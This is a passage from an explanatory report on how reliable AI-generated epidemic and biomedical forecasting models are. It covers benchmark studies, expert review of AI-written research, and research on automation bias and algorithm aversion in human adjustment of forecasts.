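Astra and Fable did well partly because they designed experiments in which the flawed simulator was still accurate, such as heating the sample gently. Opus also improved greatly at a higher reasoning setting, so not all current models have this weakness. Designing such experiments is harder for epidemics, because researchers can't rerun a flu season under different conditions.

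In one of the EpidemIQs questions, an assumption about contacts changed the advice. People in the network had three contacts on average, and each infected person would infect four others. The question was how many people to vaccinate if only those with exactly ten contacts could get the vaccine. The single agent assumed that the numbers of contacts followed a Poisson distribution, in which fewer than one person in 1,000 has exactly ten. It wrongly concluded that vaccinating highly connected people couldn't stop the epidemic. EpidemIQs tried two types of network, found the problem and answered 11.25% of the population.

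Even that answer, 11.25%, appears to be slightly too high. An infection can reach a person with ten contacts through any of them and move on to the other nine. Vaccinating a share v of the population, all with ten contacts, therefore removes 10 × 9 × v / 3 = 30v from the average of four onward infections. The epidemic stops growing when 4 − 30v = 1, which gives v = 10%. The higher figure results from overlooking that some contacts of unvaccinated people are now vaccinated. The mistake is fairly harmless because it leads to slightly too much vaccination, but simulations well above and well below the threshold would not reveal it.

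### Whether people can understand generated code

ERA's referees disagreed about how easy its programs are to check. One praised their readability, contrasting them with "black-box" AI systems. A neural network, for example, stores what it has learned in a large collection of numbers. If it had learned the wrong recovery time, there would be no line reading γ = 5 where an epidemiologist could spot the error.

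The sceptical referee added that the programs may come without arguments for why they are correct. Aygün and colleagues replied that every program is a notebook of executable code, like what a student might present at a lab meeting. Readers can read it, devise tests and rerun it. But a student can usually explain why they chose a method, whereas a search may have kept a line of code only because it improved the score.

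Another dispute was about ERA's code for the Kaggle competitions, where the language model was prompted to write its own library for gradient boosting, a common prediction method, instead of using an existing one. Even the referee who had praised ERA's readable code found the result hard to interpret. The team considered the code clear and said it performed better because it was free of the standard libraries' design choices. Both may be right, but a reviewer of the new library also has to check routine parts that many users of a standard library have already tested.

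The errors in this section suggest that readability helps most when the mistake is visible in the code and the reader knows the subject. Someone who knows the unit can easily spot the wrong recovery rate. The missing tritium term is harder to spot because there is no line to question, and the Poisson assumption looks fine until someone compares it with the data. In the repair experiment by Xu and colleagues, a language model that reviewed the code and a summary of the data gave useful feedback, but the results of statistical checks were better feedback.

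Aygün and colleagues also suggest using language models to break complicated programs into parts and to design ablation tests, which remove one part at a time and measure what changes. These tests are more useful than an explanation alone, because a language model can explain a wrong program convincingly. But they only show whether a part improves the score, not whether the part is correct. In the wrong flu program, for example, changing β from 5.1 back to a realistic 0.3 would ruin the fit.

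## What non-specialists have achieved with generated models

People with the right training found most of the errors described so far by looking for them. Developers nevertheless hope that people without such training will soon build models too. In an April 2026 post about ERA, Google Research wrote that AI-assisted science could "democratize access to computational modeling".

This could mean that existing experts produce forecasts for more diseases and places because software does most of the modelling. A rural county that has never had its own flu forecast might get one. This could also mean that non-experts build the forecasts themselves. In its passage on epidemiology, Google Research looks forward to modelling "a wider range of infections and geographies", which fits the first meaning better.

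The good results from the 2025–26 season support that first meaning, at least for three diseases in one country. Testing the second would require people who lack a particular skill to direct the software and produce models that forecast unseen outcomes. Researchers would also have to count the failures, since one good model from 50 users would not be a reason to trust the next user's model.

### The preterm-birth study

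The closest thing to such a test is *Benchmarking large language models for predictive modeling in biomedical research* (Sarwal, Tarca and colleagues, 2026). The study had eight language models write programs that estimate how far a pregnancy has advanced or predict whether the baby will arrive early. A graduate student and a high-school student prompted the language models, according to Live Science's *AI-written code can beat humans at biomedical analysis, some studies find*. They gave each language model one prompt per task and did not ask it to correct its mistakes.

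The tasks came from three DREAM challenges, competitions in which research teams work on the same biomedical data and the organisers score the teams' models on data the teams can't see. Sarwal and colleagues could therefore compare the generated models' results with those of the teams.

Eight language models attempted every task in two programming languages, R and Python. Four of them (o3-mini-high, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) completed at least one task. The other four, smaller models that the researchers ran on their own computer, completed none. The successful four completed 14 of 16 attempts in R but only seven of 16 in Python, so about a third of all 64 attempts worked.

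Some of the programs failed because they relied on software packages that don't exist or on columns that weren't in the data. These errors are much less dangerous than the silent ones in the previous section, because even a user who can't read code will notice that the program has stopped.

The table compares the best generated model for each task with the teams in the original challenges. AUROC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen woman who delivers early than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

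| Task | Measure | Best generated model | Median team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of pregnancy, from gene activity in blood | Error in weeks | 5.42 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Stage of pregnancy, from chemical tags on placental DNA | Error in weeks | 1.12 | 2.5 | 1.24 |
| Preterm birth, from vaginal bacteria | AUROC | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Early preterm birth, from vaginal bacteria | AUROC | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

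Live Science is right that the best language model was as accurate as the original teams if the comparison is with the median team, but the best teams did significantly better on the blood task and on early preterm birth. On preterm birth, the gap between 0.57 and 0.68 could be due to chance.

The median team barely beat guessing, so matching it isn't much of an achievement. A model with an AUROC of 0.57 ranks a pair of women with different outcomes correctly 57 times in 100, which is of little use to a doctor. Much better predictions of early preterm birth were possible. *Microbiome preterm birth DREAM challenge* (2023) gives the winner's AUROC as 0.87, slightly lower than the figure in the table but far above 0.59.

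The win on the placental data is more impressive. The training set had about 360,000 measurements for each of roughly 2,000 samples. With so many more measurements than samples, ordinary regression can fit the training data perfectly and still predict badly. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 both chose ridge regression, which looks for the coefficients b that minimise

Σ (y − ŷ)² + λ × Σ b²

where y is the true stage of pregnancy, ŷ is the model's estimate and λ sets how heavily to penalise large coefficients. The penalty stops the model from relying too much on a few measurements that happen to fit. The best human team used several stages of random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and added clinical information about complications in the pregnancy.

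Ridge regression is a standard method that a forecasting expert would probably have considered, but someone without statistical training might never have heard of it, so the language model supplied the missing knowledge. The generated programs also ran in a few hours, while the top three teams' models needed dozens of hours.

The comparison favoured the human teams in some ways. On the other three tasks, they could use extra information or see how earlier attempts had scored on the test data, whereas each language model had one attempt. But the table shows only the best of up to eight working programs for each task, and a user without the test answers would not know which one to pick. When the researchers gave o3-mini-high the same prompts three more times, it completed the same share of tasks, but its accuracy varied with the type of model it chose.

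The time saved can also be overstated. Live Science reports that the students had results in about three months and submitted a paper within six, while the original challenges took years. But the competing teams also had three months to build their models, according to UCSF's *AI Bots Accurately Analyze Big Data Set to Predict Preterm Birth* (2026). Most of the extra time went on compiling and publishing the results of more than 100 groups. Coding time is a fairer measure of the saving, and the successful language models usually wrote their code in two minutes or less.

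### What the experts had already supplied

Each prompt stated where the data were, how many measurements they contained, what to predict, how to split the data into training and test sets, and how to measure accuracy. People had therefore completed the question, data and score steps in the first section's table, leaving the language model to choose a method and write the program.

The earlier steps had taken a lot of work. The challenge organisers combined many studies of vaginal bacteria by placing DNA sequences from different laboratories on a shared evolutionary tree to make them comparable. *Microbiome preterm birth DREAM challenge* notes that earlier research on 12 such datasets had produced AUROC values from 0.28 to 0.79 and had no independent validation data. The organisers scored the competing models on two unpublished datasets, with 331 samples from 148 pregnant people.

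The measurements in the original studies weren't directly comparable, and a non-specialist who downloaded the studies would first have had to realise this. A program could still have joined the tables and produced a score.

Marina Sirota, one of the study's senior authors, told Live Science that the data started "in good shape". The tables had no missing values, and the students' tasks used one sample per person even where the original study had followed people over time. Flu admissions data are much less tidy. A language model that does well on a complete table may not check why a state reported nothing in August.

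The students also had expert colleagues. Sirota had co-led one of the three challenges, and Adi Tarca, the other senior author, had led the other two. The paper credits them and three others with the methodology, and a different group of three with the investigation. Two authors with expertise in R and Python reviewed the output of every program. They left the language models' mistakes in place, but they had already installed the necessary packages, a step beginners often fail at.

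The study didn't measure the students' own skills or have them work without supervision. A high-school student is unlikely to have much training in medical statistics, but may program very well. It is therefore hard to say which missing skill the language models replaced.

The study's results on data leakage are more encouraging. A common form of leakage is picking the most predictive measurements using all the data and only then setting some aside for testing. With hundreds of thousands of measurements, this can make pure noise look predictive. Sarwal and colleagues found no attempt to pass information between the training and test data in the code from the four successful language models. But the prompts specified the split, so the study can't show what would happen if a user forgot to ask for one.

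Tarca's claim is narrower than Google's. As quoted by SciTechDaily, he expects researchers with little background in data science won't always need large collaborations and can concentrate on the biomedical questions. These researchers are still domain experts who understand the data and can tell whether a prediction would be useful. The study gives his claim some support, but a biologist who got an AUROC of 0.59 would also need to know that another team had reached 0.92 to judge that 0.59 wasn't good enough.

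### Published solutions and older language models

A language model trained on the winning teams' papers might have copied their methods, a possibility Sarwal and colleagues don't discuss. The paper on the blood data appeared in 2021 and the one on vaginal bacteria in early 2024, so language models released in 2024 and 2025 may have been trained on at least one of them. But the generated models only matched the median team on those tasks, so any such training seems to have helped very little.

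The placental paper appeared in 2025, after GPT-4o's first release, and the winning team had used a different method, so copying is unlikely to explain the one clear win. GPT-4o may well have learned from older papers that regression with a penalty suits this kind of data, but an expert would have used that knowledge too. The programs also calculated their predictions from the data files, so the language model could not simply recall the answers.

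All four successful language models were available by early 2025, so they are old by the standards of late 2026. Current coding agents can run a program, read the error message and try again, and would probably have repaired many of the failed Python attempts. The one-third success rate is therefore a poor guide to what a user would experience now.

It's less clear that a newer language model would have closed the gap on early preterm birth. The human teams could use several samples from the same person and additional features of the bacteria, but the prompts included neither. A more capable agent might ask for them. Otherwise, the user would have to know that a single sample leaves out useful information.

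*Benchmarking large language models for cell-free RNA diagnostic biomarker discovery* is a similar study of six language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One task is to distinguish active tuberculosis from other respiratory illness using blood samples. The study tests whether the models can propose useful genes and build complete classifiers. It compares models rather than users, so it can't show how much the user's training matters.

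### Who did what in Google's forecasting project

Google's project is the strongest evidence that generated models can forecast epidemics, so it matters who directed it. Google Research names Zahra Shamsi, Sarah Martinson, Nicholas Reich, Martyna Plomecka and Brian Williams as the project's leaders. Martinson and Plomecka had worked on the original ERA paper as student researchers, and Reich is one of the leading specialists in epidemic forecasting. Here too, junior people had important roles alongside an expert who knew the field's data and its usual mistakes.

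Martinson and colleagues call their system "autonomous", which is fair because its search writes and tests programs without help. But people had to build the search, choose the log scale and add the automated judge. These are decisions about what counts as a good model, and a non-specialist might not know that anyone had to make them.

Reich did not co-write the ERA paper, whose COVID-19 test contained the leak, but he did co-write the later prospective study. A prospective test prevents that kind of leak whoever runs it, so this pattern suggests but does not show that his involvement made the difference.

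A University of Virginia researcher who had submitted COVID-19 forecasts to the hub also recognised the risk early. *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* (2025), posted within days of the preprint, was enthusiastic about ERA's cell biology results but more reserved about the forecasts, partly because of later corrections to hospital data. The researcher had not examined ERA's forecasts for this problem, but knew from experience with live data where to look.

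However, some of the expert guidance in ERA was fairly mechanical. In the cell biology task, Aygün and colleagues first ran the search without suggesting any method, and it produced a program that beat every published method on the leaderboard. They then had software pair up 11 base methods in all 55 possible ways, so nobody had to judge which pairs looked promising. Of the resulting programs, 29 scored higher than every method on the leaderboard.

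Many of the methods came from the leaderboard. A non-specialist could read a leaderboard like this and start the same searches, if the field already had a benchmark with published methods. In the Kaggle competitions, adding standard advice on how to win also improved ERA's results substantially. A forecasting expert could write similar advice once, and thousands of people could paste it into their prompts.

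Such advice would help most with problems its author had foreseen. The author could tell every user to keep the original version of each week's data, for instance, but couldn't warn them that one state was about to change its definition of an admission.

### ASKEM's tools for experts who don't program

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, has funded tools for a different group of users. It launched Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction and Modeling (ASKEM) so that expert modelling could keep up with disasters and other rapid changes (DARPA, 2021). An earlier programme had already produced prototypes that could extract models from old code and help people update them. DARPA later selected research teams to develop such tools, with viral epidemics as one of the main uses (DARPA, 2022).

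One of the tools, Terarium, from the company Uncharted, reconstructs working models from the equations in research papers, according to *Terarium Highlighted in Science* (Crouch, 2025). Crouch quotes the journal *Science*, which described Terarium as a way to edit models "without touching the code itself".

Suppose an epidemiologist at a health department finds a paper with a model of a flu outbreak in another country. She wants to add a vaccinated group and replace the contact rate with a local estimate. If she can't program, she would normally have to ask a colleague to rebuild the model. With a tool like Terarium, she could make the changes herself and spend her time checking whether the assumptions suit her population.

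DARPA wants users to be able to trace a model back to its sources and assumptions. An epidemiologist could then correct a misread recovery time in seconds, because she would see the source paper's wording next to the model's value. But if the paper left something out and the model did too, the two would match, and she would have to know the disease to notice the omission.

The two DARPA announcements date from the beginning of the programme, so they describe goals rather than results. To measure the benefit, epidemiologists would have to build the same models with and without the tools. Independent reviewers would also have to check the finished models, because a tool could halve the work and still produce a wrong model. Even an excellent result would mainly be evidence about domain experts who don't program, since ASKEM was meant to help them.

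### A measles forecast from eight observations

Training courses have begun to teach people how to question what coding agents produce. AMMnet, a network of researchers who work on malaria models, held one such session, *Hackathon* (2026), on 10 November. The epidemiological modeller Tran Dang Nguyen guided participants through forecasting a real measles outbreak with OpenAI's Codex. They received the first eight observations, taken two weeks apart, and had to forecast the next eight.

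They learned to turn a research question into clear instructions, look for missing data and consider up to three candidate models. They also had to read the agent's code, question its assumptions and assess the forecasts. AMMnet's summary says researchers still need judgement, especially when choosing a model and deciding how much to trust it.

Suppose, for example, that the last four observations, taken two weeks apart, are 50, 80, 120 and 168 cases, so growth has slowed from 60% to 50% to 40%. One model keeps growth at 40% every two weeks. Another lowers it by ten percentage points each time, so cases eventually decline.

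| Observation ahead | Growth stays at 40% | Growth keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| First | 235 | 218 |
| Fourth | 645 | 288 |
| Eighth | 2,479 | 87 |

The first new observation would hardly help distinguish the models, even though their final forecasts differ by a factor of 28. An agent can write both programs in a minute and draw a convincing chart for either. A user choosing between the models would want to know how many people in the area lack immunity and whether health workers have started a vaccination campaign. The eight numbers contain very little information about immunity or vaccination.

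A forecasting expert who knew nothing about measles could still see that the models disagree and widen the interval. A domain expert with no statistical training might correctly expect the outbreak to slow down but be far too confident about when. A user with neither kind of knowledge might accept the first chart, particularly if the agent produced only one. The instruction to consider several models therefore helps beginners, who can see that the models disagree even if they can't tell which is right.

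The exercise was a lesson rather than an experiment, and AMMnet's summary gives no scores. Many people who attend such sessions probably already know some epidemiology or modelling. In this session, a teacher had also chosen the outbreak, the data and the length of the forecast.

### Comparing novices with experts

The preterm-birth study, Google's project and the AMMnet session did not compare models built by novices and experts using the same modelling agent. Sarwal and colleagues compared language models with earlier human teams, and Samaei and colleagues compared a group of agents with a single agent. Such comparisons show what the software can do, but not how much its results depend on the person using it.

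Forecast hubs offer some indirect evidence. Hines and colleagues found that more experienced flu teams tended to be more accurate. Experience may have made them better, but weaker teams may also have dropped out. Most of those teams built their models by hand, so an agent might narrow the gap between beginners and veterans, or widen it if experts give much better instructions. Live Science describes a biomedical coding study in which accuracy rose sharply when a researcher reviewed the AI's plan before it wrote any code, which suggests that the user's knowledge can matter a great deal.

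A proper trial would give the same agent, data and time limit to domain experts, forecasting experts and people with neither kind of expertise. If 80% of experts and 60% of novices produced an acceptable model, researchers would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

The definition of "acceptable" would matter as much as the numbers. If everyone received a clean table and a fixed scoring rule, the agent might do nearly all the work and the groups might tie. The researchers could instead include a trap, such as the months in 2024 when hospitals didn't have to report flu admissions, and record who noticed it. They could also ask participants to choose the target. A tie on the clean task would be encouraging for non-specialists with similar tasks, but it wouldn't justify letting them forecast a new outbreak alone.

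### What a non-specialist can reasonably attempt

Someone with little training in programming or statistics can probably get a reasonable predictive model from a clean table with a clear outcome, a separate test set and a suitable measure of accuracy. Current agents should do this more reliably than the language models in the preterm-birth study did. The user would still need a benchmark to judge the result, and the study shows that a model can look quite different when compared with the median team than with the best one.

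Forecast hubs offer another well-defined task. A non-specialist could ask an agent to build a model, then compare it with a simple baseline, and the hub's median would limit the harm from a poor model. Some of these models would probably fail, since even ERA's searches, which a large research team had set up, produced some that did worse than the baseline.

The case for non-specialists is much weaker when they have to define the problem themselves. They would have to decide whether to forecast infections or hospital admissions, recognise an interruption in reporting and judge whether last year's pattern still applies. None of the projects in this section tested whether people without domain or forecasting expertise can do this with an agent's help. Advising on interventions is harder still, because an accurate forecast doesn't show that the model can predict what a vaccine would do.

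An imperfect model may still be an improvement for an office with no modeller. Ian McCulloh, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told Live Science about a client who complained that an AI system missed 15% of cases, unaware that his own staff missed 25%. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests comparing a model's errors with those of the existing method. A local health office that plans next week's staffing from last week's admissions could run a generated model alongside its usual method for a winter, record both forecasts before each outcome and see which would have been more useful.

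## What experts add when they select, adjust and review models

Experts can choose among candidate models, adjust the chosen model's forecast or review the work behind it. Most of the evidence on choosing and adjusting forecasts comes from business and from older models, because that research began long before language models could write forecasting programs. Evidence on how experts review AI-written research is newer, and there is much less of it.

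### Choosing a model

In *Judgmental Selection of Forecasting Models* (2018), Petropoulos, Kourentzes and colleagues compared people's choices of forecasting model with those made using Akaike's Information Criterion (AIC), the measure that automatic ARIMA uses to choose a model. Of the 693 people who finished the task, 487 were students and 90 described themselves as practitioners. Each worked through 32 monthly data series from a forecasting competition.

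Software fitted four versions of exponential smoothing, a method that averages past values and gives recent ones more weight, to every series. The simplest version forecasts a flat line, and the others add a trend, a yearly pattern or both. Participants saw charts of five years of data with the forecasts for the sixth year. The researchers held back the real values for that year. About half the participants picked one of the four models directly. The others ticked one box if they saw a trend and another if they saw a yearly pattern, and the software used the matching model.

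The table gives the average percentage error and a scaled error, which is the forecast error divided by the typical month-to-month change in the past data. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Percentage error | Scaled error |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 24.5% | 1.104 |
| AIC | 24.6% | 0.971 |
| One person picking a model | 23.5% | 1.031 |
| One person ticking boxes | 23.3% | 0.982 |
| Average of AIC's forecast and one person's | 22.9% | 0.930 |
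| Average of all four models | 22.0% | 0.985 |
| Votes of five people ticking boxes | 21.7% | 0.903 |

One person did about as well as AIC, with a smaller percentage error and a slightly larger scaled error. The choice of series probably helped AIC, which picked the best model for half of these 32 series but for only 36% of all 1,428 monthly series in the competition.

Groups did better, and groups of five almost always beat AIC. A group's forecast weights each model by its share of the votes, so if three people out of five vote for a model that forecasts 300 and two vote for one that forecasts 200, the group's forecast is 0.6 × 300 + 0.4 × 200 = 260. But some of the gain comes from combining models rather than from judgement, since an average of all four models, which required no judgement, had nearly as low a percentage error.

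People were clearly better than AIC at avoiding the worst of the four models. Petropoulos and colleagues had expected people to picture how the series might continue and reject forecasts that looked unreasonable. AIC can't do this, because it only measures how well a model fits the past and how complicated it is. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly, and AIC's tendency to pick simple models may also have contributed. A model without a trend can easily be the worst choice when sales are climbing, and AIC picked one for 78% of the series, although such models forecast best for only 56%.

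Software may be able to copy how people select forecasts. *Forecast selection and representativeness* describes a statistical rule that judges forecasts, before the outcomes are known, by how well they represent the behaviour of the time series, and reports that the rule can improve forecast accuracy.

The results support ordinary judgement more than expertise. Practitioners did no better than students on most measures. Differences between participants accounted for only about 0.3% of the variation in scaled error, while differences between the series accounted for 82%. However, the researchers didn't tell participants where the data came from, so nobody could use knowledge of a particular business. An epidemiologist forecasting flu admissions, by contrast, would know that a rise in November usually continues and that a sudden drop in the latest week may be due to a reporting delay.

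People who use ERA also face a different choice, because the search can produce 2,000 programs and the leading candidates may forecast very similar curves. Looking at the ten best would still help catch a program that forecasts a flat January, but it's less clear that people could spot the worst of ten plausible forecasts.

### Adjusting a forecast

Companies have long let planners change the forecasts that software produces, usually to allow for events such as promotions. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues studied more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009). In three of the companies, the changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help more than small ones, which often made forecasts less accurate. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones.

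*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, gives more detail, although its figures may differ slightly from the published ones. Three of the companies were manufacturers that made monthly forecasts, and the fourth was a retailer that made weekly ones. The table shows how often planners moved the forecast in the right direction. A change counts as large if it was bigger than the company's median change in the same direction, up or down.

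| | Small changes | Large changes |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, upward | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, downward | 77% | 82% |

The retailer's small upward changes did worse than chance. Even a change in the right direction can make a forecast worse if it goes too far. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 100, a planner raises this to 160 because of a promotion, and the shop sells 120. The planner correctly expected higher sales but increased the error from 20 to 40. An upward change helps only if the outcome is above the midpoint of the two forecasts, which is 130 here.

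When planners raised a forecast, they often raised it too far. At the retailer, upward changes increased the median error from 21% to 43%, while downward changes reduced it from 25% to 21%. For the same products and weeks, repeating the previous week's sales would have been more accurate than the planners' forecasts, whether they had adjusted up or down. The manufacturers' planners did better, reducing the median error from 20% to 18% with upward changes and from 21% to 16% with downward changes.

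Fildes and colleagues assume that planners make large changes when they have reliable information about a specific event. People may often make small changes because they think they see patterns in random variation. The working paper cites an earlier laboratory experiment in which people kept making harmful changes even when a display showed that the changes were costing them money.

Optimism about sales probably explains some of the bias in upward changes. Planners may also raise forecasts on purpose, because running out of stock can cost more than holding too much. This is a risky way to prepare for shortages, since ordering software usually assumes that the forecast is unbiased. A health official who worries about running out of beds could leave the forecast unchanged and plan for the upper end of its prediction interval.

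Planners did slightly worse in later data. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that planners' changes to software forecasts typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward changes again did more harm. The main reason for letting planners intervene is that they can use information the software lacks, but there was only weak evidence that they used it well. A statistical correction for the planners' biases improved the adjusted forecasts.

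Findings for AI-generated forecasts are similar. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) examines planners who could change a machine-learning system's forecasts. The data covered 30 million forecasts for a large European grocery retailer, according to KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*. On average, the planners' changes did not improve accuracy, again partly because of optimism.

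However, adjusting a forecast can be useful even if it doesn't make the forecast more accurate. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a field experiment at a chain that sells spare parts. When merchants could override the forecasts that fed into the ordering software, profits were 4.92% higher on average than with full automation. The researchers also found that better forecasts need not bring higher profits. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a bakery where AI support made sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but total sales fell, possibly because the bakery baked less and sold out more often. The AI support would have looked successful if researchers had measured only accuracy or waste.

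These AI systems forecast sales, and none of the studies tested changes to forecasts from programs that a language model had written. The companies' results still suggest that experts should change such a program's forecast only when they have specific information that it doesn't have. For example, knowing that several large hospitals haven't reported this week gives an epidemiologist a much better reason to raise a forecast than a feeling that the curve looks a bit low.

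Some developers now want software to make the adjustments too. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) presents an agent that revises a statistical forecast through a limited set of actions and must give evidence for each one. This would at least leave a record of the changes, which planners often don't. In Russia, researchers at ITMO University and the Smorodintsev Research Institute of Influenza have a prototype that keeps the epidemiologist in charge of adjustments. According to CNews' *В ИТМО разработали ИИ-систему для оперативного мониторинга заболеваемости гриппом и ОРВИ*, a specialist can tell it that "the peak should be higher", and it converts the comment into changes to the model's parameters that people can inspect.

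This is better than editing the final number. To raise the peak, the system might have to assume that each infected person infects 1.8 others instead of 1.4, and the epidemiologist can then judge whether 1.8 is plausible. An optimistic or pessimistic comment would still bias the forecast, though. The institute already publishes weekly forecasts from parts of the system, but its specialists have not yet evaluated the written reports.

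### Reviewing AI-written research

Reviewers can ask whether the question made sense, whether the experiments could answer it and whether the conclusion follows, so they have more to judge than a planner who sees one number. Such reviewers found the missing tritium term in the TMAP8 study.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how people who know a subject extremely well judge AI-written research on it. They took research questions from two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS machine-learning conference but were not yet public, so an agent could not look up the answers. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of language-model use to write a paper on each question, plus additional computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the result as if for the conference.

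The agents did all the engineering, including reviewing the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. But the two papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

One question, closely related to forecasting, was how to detect that new data differ from the data behind a model's predictions, as happens when a new variant changes the link between infections and admissions. The models make predictions from tables of data. The agent tried six statistics calculated from a model's internal workings, found that none gave an advantage and concluded that looking inside the model doesn't help. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original paper, called this "a huge leap". The failure of six statistics is only weak evidence that no statistic would work. Other researchers had also already done most of what the paper contained.

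The other question was about the personalities language models can adopt and how to control them. David Africa found the agent's experiments hard to understand. The main traits looked hand-picked, there was little justification for the training data, and one of the measures might have been circular.

The agents had received much of this criticism before they finished. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, and one of these had pointed out that six hand-designed statistics couldn't establish the general claim. Another had called the traits hand-picked. The human experts recognised which objections were fatal, whereas the AI reviewers listed the same objections among many minor ones. The agents responded to the AI reviews mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

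The experts also thought the agents had started with reasonable ideas, similar to the experts' own early ones. But the agent working on personalities, which had planned 42 hours of exploration, settled on a method after five. The other agent dropped all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. Neither started over, and both finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent. Someone who had worked on the problem for months would be more likely to know that a quick failure on a small dataset isn't a good reason to abandon an idea.

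Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that members of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The researchers repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, but newer models such as GPT-6 Astra might do better.

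The study's reviewers also had unusually narrow expertise, since they had already spent months on the exact question. A conference reviewer may have only a few hours and a less suitable background, so the results don't show that any trained scientist would have caught the same problems. For a generated flu model, the closest equivalent would be a review by someone who has built flu models from the same hospital data.

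### Automation bias

Experts have to look for errors to catch them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it enough. People are most prone to it when the software is usually right, because most of their checks find nothing.

The manufacturers' data from Fildes and colleagues show how this could happen. When planners left a forecast unchanged, its median error was 14%, compared with 22% for a forecast that repeated last month's sales, so leaving it alone was usually sensible. But the mean error of the unchanged forecasts was 61%, compared with 38% for repeating last month's sales, so a small number of them must have been extremely wrong. Planners could have found some of these by comparing them with the latest sales. They may have trusted the software too much or had too many products to check.

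*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an experiment that measured how far people moved their forecasts towards advice, on a scale from 0 (ignored it) to 1 (adopted it completely). The average was 0.65 for advice from a company's AI system, and 0.55 each for a personal AI assistant and a human expert. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the difference isn't good evidence that people trusted AI more than the expert.

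Final forecasts were more accurate on average, so relying on the advice generally helped. But the same weights would be harmful when the advice is wrong. Suppose an epidemiologist correctly expects 200 admissions, but an AI system counts some patients twice and forecasts 300. With a weight of 0.65 on the AI, the final forecast is 0.35 × 200 + 0.65 × 300 = 265.

A second AI system may offer no protection. When participants saw forecasts from both AI sources, they gave a weight of 0.37 to the company's system and 0.28 to the personal one, again totaling 0.65. If both systems double-count the patients, the epidemiologist's final forecast is still 265. People might give less weight to a forecast that looks odd, but 300 admissions is plausible for a winter week.

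This experiment measured reliance on advice, and automation bias is the part of that reliance that people would give up if they checked the advice properly. To test for it directly, researchers could plant errors in some of the AI's work and count how many people found them. For generated models, they could give epidemiologists two versions of a program, one with the incorrect recovery rate of 5 per day from the earlier example, and tell half of them that an AI system had already checked the code. If fewer people in that half found the error, being told about the check would have caused the difference.

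### Illusions of understanding

People are also less likely to check a result they think they already understand. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett argue that AI tools can make scientists believe they understand more than they do. Scientists may think they can explain something because a tool predicts it accurately. They may also believe they have explored every promising hypothesis when they have explored only those that suit the tool, or treat its output as objective even though its data and design reflect people's choices.

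A modeller who had only the flu program with the wrong recovery rate might mistake its good fit for an explanation of the epidemic. The agent that tried six statistics explored too narrowly. Its paper contained so much work that a less specialised reader could easily have thought it had covered the possibilities, but Nguyen knew how much was missing.

Experts don't need to follow a model's reasoning when other evidence can settle the question. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, distinguishes between how scientists discover an idea and how they justify it. In one project on the mathematics of knots, neural networks found patterns that suggested new conjectures, and mathematicians then proved theorems. The networks' opaque reasoning didn't matter because anyone with the training could follow the proofs.

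Prospective testing gives forecasters something similar, though weaker. If a generated model forecasts flu admissions well for several winters, a hospital can use it to plan staffing without understanding every line. The hospital still wouldn't know why admissions rise, but it may not need to. Messeri and Crockett's warning matters more when the model is used to predict the effect of closing schools, because a winter with open schools doesn't directly test that prediction.

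Scientists also fooled themselves before they had AI tools. The developers of Google Flu Trends put too much faith in a close fit to past flu seasons. AI-generated models could help prevent this, because a researcher can ask for five with different explanations and see whether the data distinguish between them. This only works if the researcher keeps comparing them after finding a convincing one.

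### Rejecting a better model

People can also trust automation too little. In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithm forecasts better than a person does.

Suppose a generated model misses by an average of 20 admissions in 19 weeks of the winter and by 100 in one other week, while a hand-built model misses by 30 every week. The generated model is still more accurate on average, with a mean error of 24 over the 20 weeks. A health department that drops it after the bad week would probably get worse forecasts, unless the large miss was a sign that conditions had changed or large misses are especially harmful.

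The label "AI" may make this reaction stronger. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) describes two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. People made larger corrections when a forecasting system did badly, and the effect was stronger for AI systems. John Aloysius, one of the researchers, thinks people expect more from AI, so they are more disappointed when it fails.

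McKinley, Brau and Aloysius also report in their abstract that users at the retailer made larger changes to AI forecasts overall, which had not happened in the laboratory. The retailer's staff were also getting used to a new system, so the label is only one possible reason. But people made smaller changes as the forecasts improved, which suggests that aversion can fade if users regularly see how the model has performed.

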